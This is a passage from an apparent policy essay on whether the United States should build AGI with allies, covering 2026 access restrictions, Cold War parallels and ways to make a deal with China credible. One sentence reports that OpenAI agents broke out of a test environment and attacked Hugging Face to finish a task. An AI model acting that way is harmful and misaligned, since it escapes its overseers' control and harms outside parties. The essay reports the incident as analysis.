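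Talent may be a better reason for the United States to work with allies. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build a system that would leave their own countries powerless. Some Americans might refuse to work on a purely national project, especially under a president they disliked, but accept strict security rules in an international one. Chips are probably the strongest reason. The members could give the United States priority access to the best processors. They could also promise large orders in advance, which would help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand.

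The allies' reason for joining is simpler, since they would otherwise have almost no control over AGI. MacAskill suggests that they form a group before talking to Washington so that they can get better terms, and lists threats they could make. They could withhold lithography machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also buy as many chips as possible and use them only in an international project. At the extreme, some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

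MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far outside what seems likely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed an intelligence explosion was close and they might lose all their power to whoever got there first. But he considers it more likely that American leaders will see AI as something like electricity or the internet. The threats would then look absurd, and Washington would care mostly about sharing costs. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible because his plan requires so little of the United States. The voting rules do require little, but six-of-nine control over decrypting the weights would be a major concession.

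A more ordinary threat is to build a competitor, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the joint venture through which France, Germany, Spain and Britain challenged Boeing, partly to avoid an American monopoly. Allies with their own laboratory could leave the coalition without losing access to advanced AI. They could also threaten to cut corners on safety or sell their model weights to China, though doing either would make everyone less safe, including them.

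### What allies learned in 2026

The June 12 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to foreigners inside the United States, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Because Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. Four days later, the conservative American outlet Human Events, relaying another report, said the administration was refusing the models even to the G7 countries (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026).

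The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a copy of an Axios report, notes that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. The article also reports that Anthropic was continuing a programme meant to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, so the allies regained some access.

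An order like this would be a serious problem for MacAskill's project, which would hire a company such as Anthropic. The Commerce Department could lock out every Japanese or Dutch engineer with one letter, without sending soldiers into a data centre. To prevent this, the treaty would have to override American export law, and Congress would have to leave it that way. The partners had no treaty in June 2026, so the episode does not prove that Washington would break one. But the United States ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, despite their wartime agreements.

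Britain had another warning in the autumn that its access to American AI models depended on one administration's changing view. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the country's AI Security Institute access to unreleased models, which the institute tests for dangerous abilities. By October 11 it had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is good news for allied safety testing, but Britain had faced losing that access even though it belongs to the Five Eyes and founded Pax Silica with the United States.

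It is also uncertain who in America makes these decisions. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House had begun choosing which companies could use the newest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official said the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report.

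Allied politicians took the June order as a warning about dependence. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that leaders and public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a "wake-up call" and frontier models "critical infrastructure". Three of those four countries would be founders under MacAskill's plan. India asked Washington to promise that it would not happen again, according to Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute.

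Simanjuntak finds that most Southeast Asian governments are hedging. By June only Singapore and the Philippines had signed the Pax Silica declaration. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia had made their own trade agreements with the United States, which gave them many of the same benefits without publicly choosing sides. The two signatories had different motives. In a 2026 survey by the ISEAS institute in Singapore, 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents said they would choose the United States over China if they had to. In Singapore 66.3 percent said they would choose China, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier, even though American forces use the country's bases. Singapore trades heavily with China, and Simanjuntak sees its signature as an easy way to stay on good terms with both powers.

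These are opinions about a forced choice, which governments will avoid for as long as they can. Still, a joint AGI project would require much more than signing a short declaration. Singapore would have to give up large training runs of its own and might have to stop trading AI products with China. Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian countries could bargain as a group for a promise of notice before Washington restricts access to models. She thinks they probably won't manage it, because the countries with the most minerals can get better deals alone.

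Washington's exceptions for itself make it harder for its partners to stay loyal. Policy analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted by the American think tank CEPA, used the phrase "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" to describe the US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

### Building without Washington

The Netherlands and Germany, both founding members in MacAskill's plan, are already preparing an alternative. On December 2, 2026, they joined France, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that would belong to a consortium of governments. The European Commission supports it, and other states can join. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is meant to do frontier AI work that reduces Europe's reliance on American and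 Chinese providers, and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI is closer to joint development than anything in Pax Silica, because several governments would own the laboratory together. But it is a research institute with no announced plan to train a model that could compete with the American ones. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientific research among the laboratory's subjects. EFAI's first phase has just over €1 billion, some of it in computing time and engineering help rather than cash. AMD, an American chip company, is a founding partner, so the laboratory would not be independent of American hardware.

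The seven governments are also considering setting aside 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running nonstop. If those chips were as fast as an H100, they would provide less than 1 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Europeans disagree about whether to spend more. The scenario *Europe 2031* describes a continent that loses access to the best American models and becomes poor and powerless. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects that this story encourages Europeans to accept almost any terms for access, including giving American cloud companies energy and permits. She also considers it dangerous to let European factories depend on American language models. A government that expects AGI soon could reply that a laboratory with 11,400 chips will not protect factories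 in time.

A share in MacAskill's project would offer more than the access Caffarra warns against, since the allies would have votes, chips on their own soil and part of the model weights. Washington has offered nothing like this, and European governments do not yet have a competitor that would give them the leverage to demand it. Europe's Airbus eventually won more than half of its market, but it took over thirty years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing.

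## What happened when earlier alliances tried to keep a technology to themselves?

Earlier Western alliances usually slowed their rival for a time and then faced a rival programme. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. CoCom, the committee through which the West restricted exports to communist countries, helped keep Soviet computers years behind Western ones, though they would probably have lagged anyway. Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill modelled his plan, connected most of the world, but the Soviet bloc set up its own organisation. The United States also tended to change the terms of these alliances once it needed its partners less.

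### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an extremely powerful explosive. By September 1941 Churchill and his military chiefs had approved a bomb programme. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned that even with a trusted neighbour, Britain should not put itself "completely at his mercy".

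A year later the Manhattan Project was far ahead. Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to admit British scientists. Britain now had to ask for a partnership it had turned down when it had the most to offer.

The Quebec Agreement (1943), which Aschenbrenner takes as his model for a coalition, reflects Britain's weaker position. It gave each government a veto over the other's use of the bomb and barred both from sharing information about it with anyone else without the other's consent. But Churchill gave up any claim to the industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian ran the collaboration. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but sharing information about the large plants, the hardest part to build, required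 special arrangements.

Britain used its right of consent once, at a committee meeting on July 4, 1945, when its representatives agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The committee also gave the United States all the uranium the two countries obtained while the war lasted. The British members pointed out that this would leave Britain without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

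In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about this promise, and he died seven months after making it.

Congress knew nothing of either agreement when it wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had a spy network in Canada, and legislators changed a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". The Act, which Truman signed in August, allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, including civilian data. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the bill, later told Churchill that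 there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain still had bargaining power because it received half of the uranium shipped from the Belgian Congo and the American programme was short of ore. In January 1948, it gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and let the Americans have more of the uranium in return for technical information. The Americans got what they wanted, but the two sides soon disagreed about how much information Britain should receive.

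Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Congress restored full nuclear cooperation with Britain only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed American leaders. The military alliance continued throughout, but the technical partnership resumed when Britain could do much of the work itself.

### How long the monopoly lasted

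The United States and Britain also tried to control the raw materials. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to buy up uranium and thorium, another metal that can be turned into bomb fuel. Groves had sent geologists around the world and collected information on more than fifty countries. To keep the spending secret, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

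The trust came close to a monopoly. In a letter of December 3, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, Groves estimated that the countries in the trust's group controlled 97 percent of the world's current uranium output and about 65 percent of its thorium. But he warned that complete control was impossible. The group held only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that countries might mine regardless of cost, and Russia and Argentina shared the rest. Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that month that there was no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*).

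Stalin had already found another source. On November 23, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the Soviet Union signed a secret treaty that made it the only buyer of uranium from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. The treaty resembled the Western one with Belgium for the Congo's ore. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that Stalin's officials, whose spies kept them well informed, may have copied the Western treaty. The Red Army also controlled richer deposits across the border in Saxony. In 1948 nearly half of the 7,966 people working in the Jáchymov enterprise were German prisoners of war.

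The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet atomic project. A graphite reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago would have needed more uranium than the Soviets could obtain before the summer of 1945, according to The New York Review of Books. By 1948 they were mining enough for industrial production. The shortage also tightened the rival bloc, because Czechoslovakia's uranium mines were one reason Stalin decided to bind the country more closely to the Soviet Union.

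Groves expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. In September 1945 he thought the Soviet Union might need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he said five to twenty, and in November fifteen to twenty if it worked in complete secrecy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, he wrote in June 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. They tested one on August 29, 1949, four years after the surrender.

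The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer than Groves, though they lacked access to most of his secrets. In 1946 they estimated that another country would need about five years to build a bomb. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, explains that Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and rightly saw industry as the hardest part. But Groves did not expect Stalin to force an exhausted country to do the work whatever the hardship, and he seems to have ignored Soviet espionage.

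Klaus Fuchs, the best-known atomic spy, gained access through the alliance. A German refugee who had become a British subject, he arrived with the British scientific mission in December 1943 and later worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. He gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and they copied its design for their first test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, estimates that espionage saved it one to two years. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, also spied for the Soviets.

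Pooling gave the Soviet Union more ways to obtain the secrets, but a purely American project would have leaked too. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the plutonium design, as Fuchs did. Fuchs's confession, which became public in February 1950, damaged Britain more than the United States because it ended the remaining hope of a joint programme.

### CoCom and the embargo on the Soviet bloc

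The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. It did not involve joint development. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Members met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of forbidden goods, and enforced them through their own laws. Japan joined in 1952, and there were 17 members by the end.

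The allies argued from the beginning about which goods to embargo. The United States wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, while Western Europe wanted to keep trading in anything without a clear military use. In 1951 Congress threatened to stop aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but presidents repeatedly made exceptions. The allies shortened the embargo lists considerably in 1954. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter embargo on China that they had adopted during the Korean War, and most of the others soon followed.

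The delay was clearest in computing. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its East European allies gave up many of their own designs and agreed to build copies of IBM's System/360. IBM had begun delivering the System/360 in 1965, and the first copies appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling its successor. East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production, but never managed to make it in quantity.

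Smugglers got some of the best equipment past the export controls. In November 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer that a West German dealer was shipping to the Soviet Union through South Africa. Legitimate manufacturers cheated too. From 1982 to 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviets with computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, which Toshiba Machine had described as simpler models on its export forms. American officials said the machines helped Soviet submarines run more quietly, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. An employee of a Japanese trading company exposed the sale, and Congress barred both manufacturers from the American market for three years.

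The United States also bent the rules, and by the late 1970s it was asking CoCom for more exceptions than any other member. In 1982 President Reagan did the opposite and tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology, though CoCom had not banned it. France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, whose prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was one of Reagan's closest allies, resisted, and he withdrew the sanctions within five months. The 2026 rule on remote access to chips similarly reaches into foreign businesses, but today's allies have fewer alternatives to American chips than Europe had to American turbines.

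Scholars doubt that the embargo achieved much. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968) that it had done little to slow Soviet economic or military growth and had probably strengthened Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno found in *Economic Containment* (1992) that CoCom worked best when its lists were short and focused on military items, and when the United States followed the rules it wanted others to follow.

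It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet Union's technological lag came from the CoCom embargo and how much from its own economic system. Soviet factories also lagged in cars and household goods, which the West was not trying to withhold. Managers had yearly production targets and could lose their bonuses if they stopped a line to install new equipment. China's chip companies compete for customers and have much stronger reasons to innovate, so export controls may delay them less than CoCom seemed to delay the Soviet Union.

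Controls on China also cost the countries that impose them more than controls on the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union was a small market for most Western companies, whereas China has been one of ASML's largest. CoCom survived until March 1994 partly because it required its members to give up fairly little. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its members replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia and lets each government decide what to export.

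### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat is closer to MacAskill's plan than CoCom was because its members jointly built and owned something. Eleven countries set it up in August 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The American member, Comsat, was a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, and it also managed the system. Forethought considers Intelsat a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN because AGI is likely to be mainly a commercial technology. It also regards Intelsat as proof that governments can share a project of great strategic value.

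The United States, through Comsat, started with 61 percent of the votes. Western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent. Later members could take at most 17 percent in total, reducing existing members' shares in proportion, so Comsat could never fall below 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). But an important decision needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own votes. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed at least two partners to pass an important one. At the beginning, Britain's 8.4 percent and France's 6.1 percent would have been enough.

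These terms were temporary, and the partners changed them in the next round of negotiations. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, whatever their shares. Comsat also had to hand over management to an international staff by the end of the decade. As other countries sent more traffic by satellite, the American share fell to about a quarter around 1980, and the United States could no longer block a decision alone.

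American leaders accepted this partly because foreign governments ran most telephone networks outside the United States. A satellite was nearly useless if those governments would not build ground stations and connect their customers. The allies kept this bargaining power after the satellites were in orbit.

Members of the alliance still built competitors. In the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French–German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. That gave the French a strong argument for a European launcher, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Europe also started its own satellite organisation, Eutelsat. In 1984 Reagan approved private American competitors to Intelsat, which helped end the near-monopoly of a consortium the United States had founded.

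The Soviet Union was never far behind in the basic technology. It put its first Molniya communications satellite into orbit in April 1965, 17 days after Intelsat's first. It disliked Intelsat because Americans controlled it and because votes depended on telephone traffic, of which the Soviet Union had very little. In November 1971 it and eight other communist countries signed an agreement to create Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote. By the early 1980s Intelsat had more than 100 members and Intersputnik had fewer than 20.

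The two blocs still connected their systems when it suited them. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to run their emergency hotline through both Intelsat and Molniya satellites. China joined Intelsat in 1977, after the consortium gave the Chinese seat to Beijing instead of Taiwan.

| Alliance | Did the rival fall behind? | Did it build its own bloc or programme? | Did the alliance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
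| Atomic partnership, 1943–1946 | Yes, by four years | Yes, with uranium from Eastern Europe | No. The US cut Britain off within a year of the war's end, and cooperation resumed in 1958 |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Yes in computing, but partly for its own reasons | Yes, mostly by copying Western designs | Yes, for 44 years, with frequent exceptions and evasion |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Not in basic technology, but its network stayed small | Yes, Intersputnik | Yes, while the US gave up voting control and members built competitors |

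Three cases are too few to estimate odds from, and all involve the same leading power and main rival. They are most relevant to an AI coalition in how each partner's bargaining power changed. Britain lost its influence when America no longer needed British scientists, regained a little through the Congo's uranium, and recovered its place after building its own weapons. Intelsat's members gained influence because the United States still needed their networks. The Netherlands and Japan would be in a similar position as long as the project needed new chips.

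### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) criticises the habit of treating AI as a nuclear weapon. She accepts one part of the analogy, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and a few chief executives can decide to release a powerful model. But voters elect the president, and Congress or the armed forces may be able to stop a reckless one, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors. She wants binding rules for every developer and thinks it may be necessary to delay releases and restrict AI that improves itself.

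An AI coalition would also have to pool technology that private companies own. The Manhattan Project was a government programme. Comsat was private, but Congress had made it the only American company in Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Five large American developers now compete at the frontier of AI, so a government that wanted Intelsat's structure would have to choose one or persuade them to combine. Allied partners would then depend on that company's contracts as well as on a treaty.

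AI companies also make money by distributing their models widely, whereas nuclear states try to keep every warhead under guard. Unlike warheads, AI agents can act on their own. Gibbons contrasts the military's standard of "surety", which requires weapons to be safe, secure and under control, with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete a task. An agreement like Quebec's would be hard to apply to AI. A partner can approve or refuse the dropping of a bomb, but people use an AI model millions of times a day, so partners would have to decide in advance which uses needed everyone's consent.

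Software is also much easier to copy. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took most of the four years. A stolen model could run the same week on chips that China already owns. The Soviet experience therefore probably overstates how long a lead would last after a theft. According to Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary, an analysis in *Foreign Affairs* also warns that governments can track nuclear materials much more easily than AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt.

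Denying rivals chips is more promising than denying them uranium was. Groves assumed that a country needed a working stock of about 100 tons of uranium and thorium for an atomic project. Once it had that, being cut off from the Congo mattered much less. AI developers need more and better chips every year to stay at the frontier. If China received no new chips from any source, including its own factories, and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China's share would fall from about 10 percent to 4 percent after one year and below 2 percent after two. China does make chips, so its share would fall more slowly, but allied controls can still keep working for years if the allies keep agreeing to them, as CoCom's members did.

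The atomic race also had a clear finish. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and Truman announced within a month that the monopoly was over. Even so, Gordin notes that forecasters had meant different things by "having a bomb", such as understanding the design, producing the fuel, running a first test or building a stockpile. He sees the same problem in predictions of AGI, where nobody has fully specified what they are predicting. A coalition could announce that it had AGI and China could claim the same, and neither could settle the question with a single test.

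The Manhattan Project also began as a race against a rival that turned out to be far behind. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the work continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious programme of its own. If China turned out not to be racing towards superintelligence, a coalition with trillions of dollars invested and thousands of staff might find it just as hard to stop.

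## Could a coalition lead to an agreement with China, or would it get in the way?

A coalition would have a better chance of reaching an agreement with China if it accepted limits on itself before it pulled far ahead. Most supporters instead plan to build the lead first and offer an agreement afterwards, when little would force the coalition to keep its word. In 2026 the United States strengthened its bloc and talked to Beijing in the same months. The talks produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and some general language about human control, but no limit on the AI that either country may build.

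### Win first, negotiate later

While the race is close, China has little reason to accept limits because it might still win, and the coalition risks losing if it slows down. Once the coalition is far ahead, China is less likely to win and the coalition has more to offer, such as new medicines and cheap AI services. The coalition also has a reason to be generous, since a nuclear power that expects to lose everything is dangerous. Beijing might then prefer a share of the benefits to continuing a race it is losing. The entente's offer to rivals and Aschenbrenner's late bargain both rely on this reasoning.

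Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a version based on chip supply in *Chips for Peace*, which the legal site Lawfare published in July 2024. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise get little. They would also stop non-members from undercutting these rules, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing. A country outside the group would then have to choose between regulating its developers and going without the best hardware.

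Chips are a better inducement than benefits promised for after the race. AI developers need new chips every year, so China would be rewarded throughout the agreement. The coalition could stop deliveries if a Chinese laboratory broke the rules, and China could stop following the rules if deliveries stopped.

But the offer works only while China wants the chips. Washington already allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The lack of orders does not test O'Keefe's plan directly, because Washington did not ask China to regulate AI in return, but it suggests that Beijing will give up a good deal of computing power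 to avoid depending on an American supplier.

The United States tried something similar with the atomic bomb. In June 1946, when no other country had one, it proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic work. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, said America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan was never adopted. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after Soviet forces had roughly caught up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, however, most of the world's governments promised not to build nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology. This history suggests that a leading country can trade benefits for restraint more easily with weaker states than with its main rival.

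### Why China might not believe the offer

Political scientists call the Soviet difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon explained it in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article in *International Organization*. War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway is that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later. Its rival may attack while it still can, even though both would be better off with a lasting settlement.

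The same reasoning applies to a race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 1 in total and racing would destroy 0.2 of it through expense and accidents.

| Outcome | Worth to China | Worth to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Both race now | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| China holds back, and the coalition keeps its promise | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| China holds back, and the coalition breaks its promise | 0.1 | 0.9 |

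Both sides would rather see the promise kept than race. But if China holds back and the coalition pulls ahead, the coalition can take 0.9 instead of 0.6, leaving China with 0.1 instead of the promised 0.4. China can foresee this, so if nothing binds the coalition, China does better by racing now for 0.3.

China could accept the deal without being certain that the coalition would honor it. If China thinks the coalition will keep its promise with probability *q*, the deal is worth 0.4*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which beats 0.3 when *q* is above two-thirds. The coalition could offer up to 0.5 before it would rather race, but even then *q* would have to be above one-half. Giving China part of its share in advance helps more. If China received 0.15 at the start, in a form that nobody could take back, and was promised the other 0.25 later, *q* would only have to exceed one-third.

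Aschenbrenner's timing avoids this problem at the very end, when China has already lost and its alternative to a deal is worth 0.1, so almost any offer looks good. But Chinese leaders can foresee that position years earlier, which gives them a reason to race, steal or sabotage before they reach it.

They also have examples of countries that disarmed and were later attacked. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

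### What could bind the coalition

One remedy is to give China some of the keys to the project's models, or a veto over how the coalition used them, so that the coalition would need China's consent to take more than its share. But whoever held the machines could probably work around the keys, as in MacAskill's plan, and China would have less leverage than the allies because it would have no chip factories that the project needed. Giving China a real veto would also mean admitting the rival that the coalition was created to beat.

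Verification would let China know whether the coalition was keeping its word, but its value depends on how much time China would have to respond to cheating. Suppose a secret project needs six months to gain an overwhelming lead and inspectors discover it after two. China then has four months to restart its own work or threaten the data centres. If an intelligence explosion shortened the six months to two, the inspectors' warning would come too late. Verification also can't stop a government from openly breaking a promise. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear agreement, but the United States still left the agreement in 2018.

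Joint control of chips could reduce what the coalition would gain by cheating, which is 0.3 in the example. If China could disable enough of the coalition's chips to bring the value of cheating below 0.6, the coalition would do better to keep the deal. Governments could house part of each side's chips in third countries, with guards from both sides, so that neither could use them alone. China would have to expose its own chips in the same way. This is probably the most convincing guarantee because it does not depend on anyone's intentions, but it is also the one armed forces would resist most.

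All of these guarantees take time to build, and a coalition has the most reason to accept them while China can still hurt it. If it waits to bargain until it has won, it will have to give up control when it no longer needs anything in return, which is when the guarantees will be hardest to get.

Allies could make an American promise to China somewhat easier to believe. An American president can withdraw from an agreement unilaterally, but a coalition whose rules required Dutch and Japanese consent could not withdraw so quickly. Several partners also trade heavily with China and would lose money if the agreement collapsed. But their involvement makes the promise more credible only if Washington cannot ignore their veto, and under MacAskill's design it might be able to.

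### Plans that begin with China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, instead propose that the United States and China agree first and bring in other countries afterwards. They would be the first members of an executive council and would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely.

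The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit, and MacAskill would let members use a thousand times that limit outside his project. The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

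To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through supply records, power use and whistleblowers. Governments would gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. The researchers designed the system for two governments that distrust each other, so it would let each gather its own information about the other.

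Allies would play a smaller part in this agreement than in a coalition. The researchers expect the two superpowers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions where offers fail. The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which might include the Netherlands, but the researchers want few parties in charge so that the rules can change quickly. The agreement would still depend on the allies' companies. Inspectors can track new chips only because so few firms make them.

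The researchers reject a Western race because they think nobody, including democratic governments and international bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and the researchers consider even that unacceptable. They also don't think the United States could stop alone, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two superpowers stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up America's lead, delay useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

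A companion essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025), argues that rivals sometimes make great sacrifices to unite against a shared threat. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But Japanese troops were already in China, whereas many leaders do not believe in superintelligence. The Institute concedes that the threat may not look clear or external, but hopes it will become clearer. It also notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again within a year of Japan's surrender.

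AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, describes a different bargain, which its six writers call Plan A. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Governments also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could respond to cheating by destroying the other's AI chips. The writers recommend this plan but do not expect it to happen.

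Under Plan A, allies would not need votes in an American project, because their own companies could reach the frontier using published research. Chinese companies could do the same, so the plan would deliberately eliminate the lead that a coalition exists to protect. Plan A opposes a race on the grounds that the winner probably wouldn't have much of a lead or slow down voluntarily for safety. Even if the winner's AI obeyed, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. An allied coalition would enlarge that group a little but would not make the AI any easier to control.

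A research ban and Plan A both avoid the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. If nobody pulls ahead, China's position never falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and nobody has to rely on a promise from a much stronger rival. But if a secret project made a breakthrough during a research ban, it might have no close competitor. A cheater under Plan A would start only slightly ahead of everyone else, though anyone with enough chips, including governments that never signed, could use the published methods.

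Amodei moved some way toward these ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. In June he had proposed that the allies contain China if it refused their standards. He now called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

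American companies could do much of this without Beijing, and a lead of six or seven months might be enough for a short slowdown. A longer one would require Chinese developers to slow down too. By itself, that would be a smaller concession for China than the June terms, since it would not have to dismantle its surveillance system. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that American companies were really slowing down, and they might not trust evaluators those companies had invited in.

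### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have been much more modest than any of these plans. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which seemed likely to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

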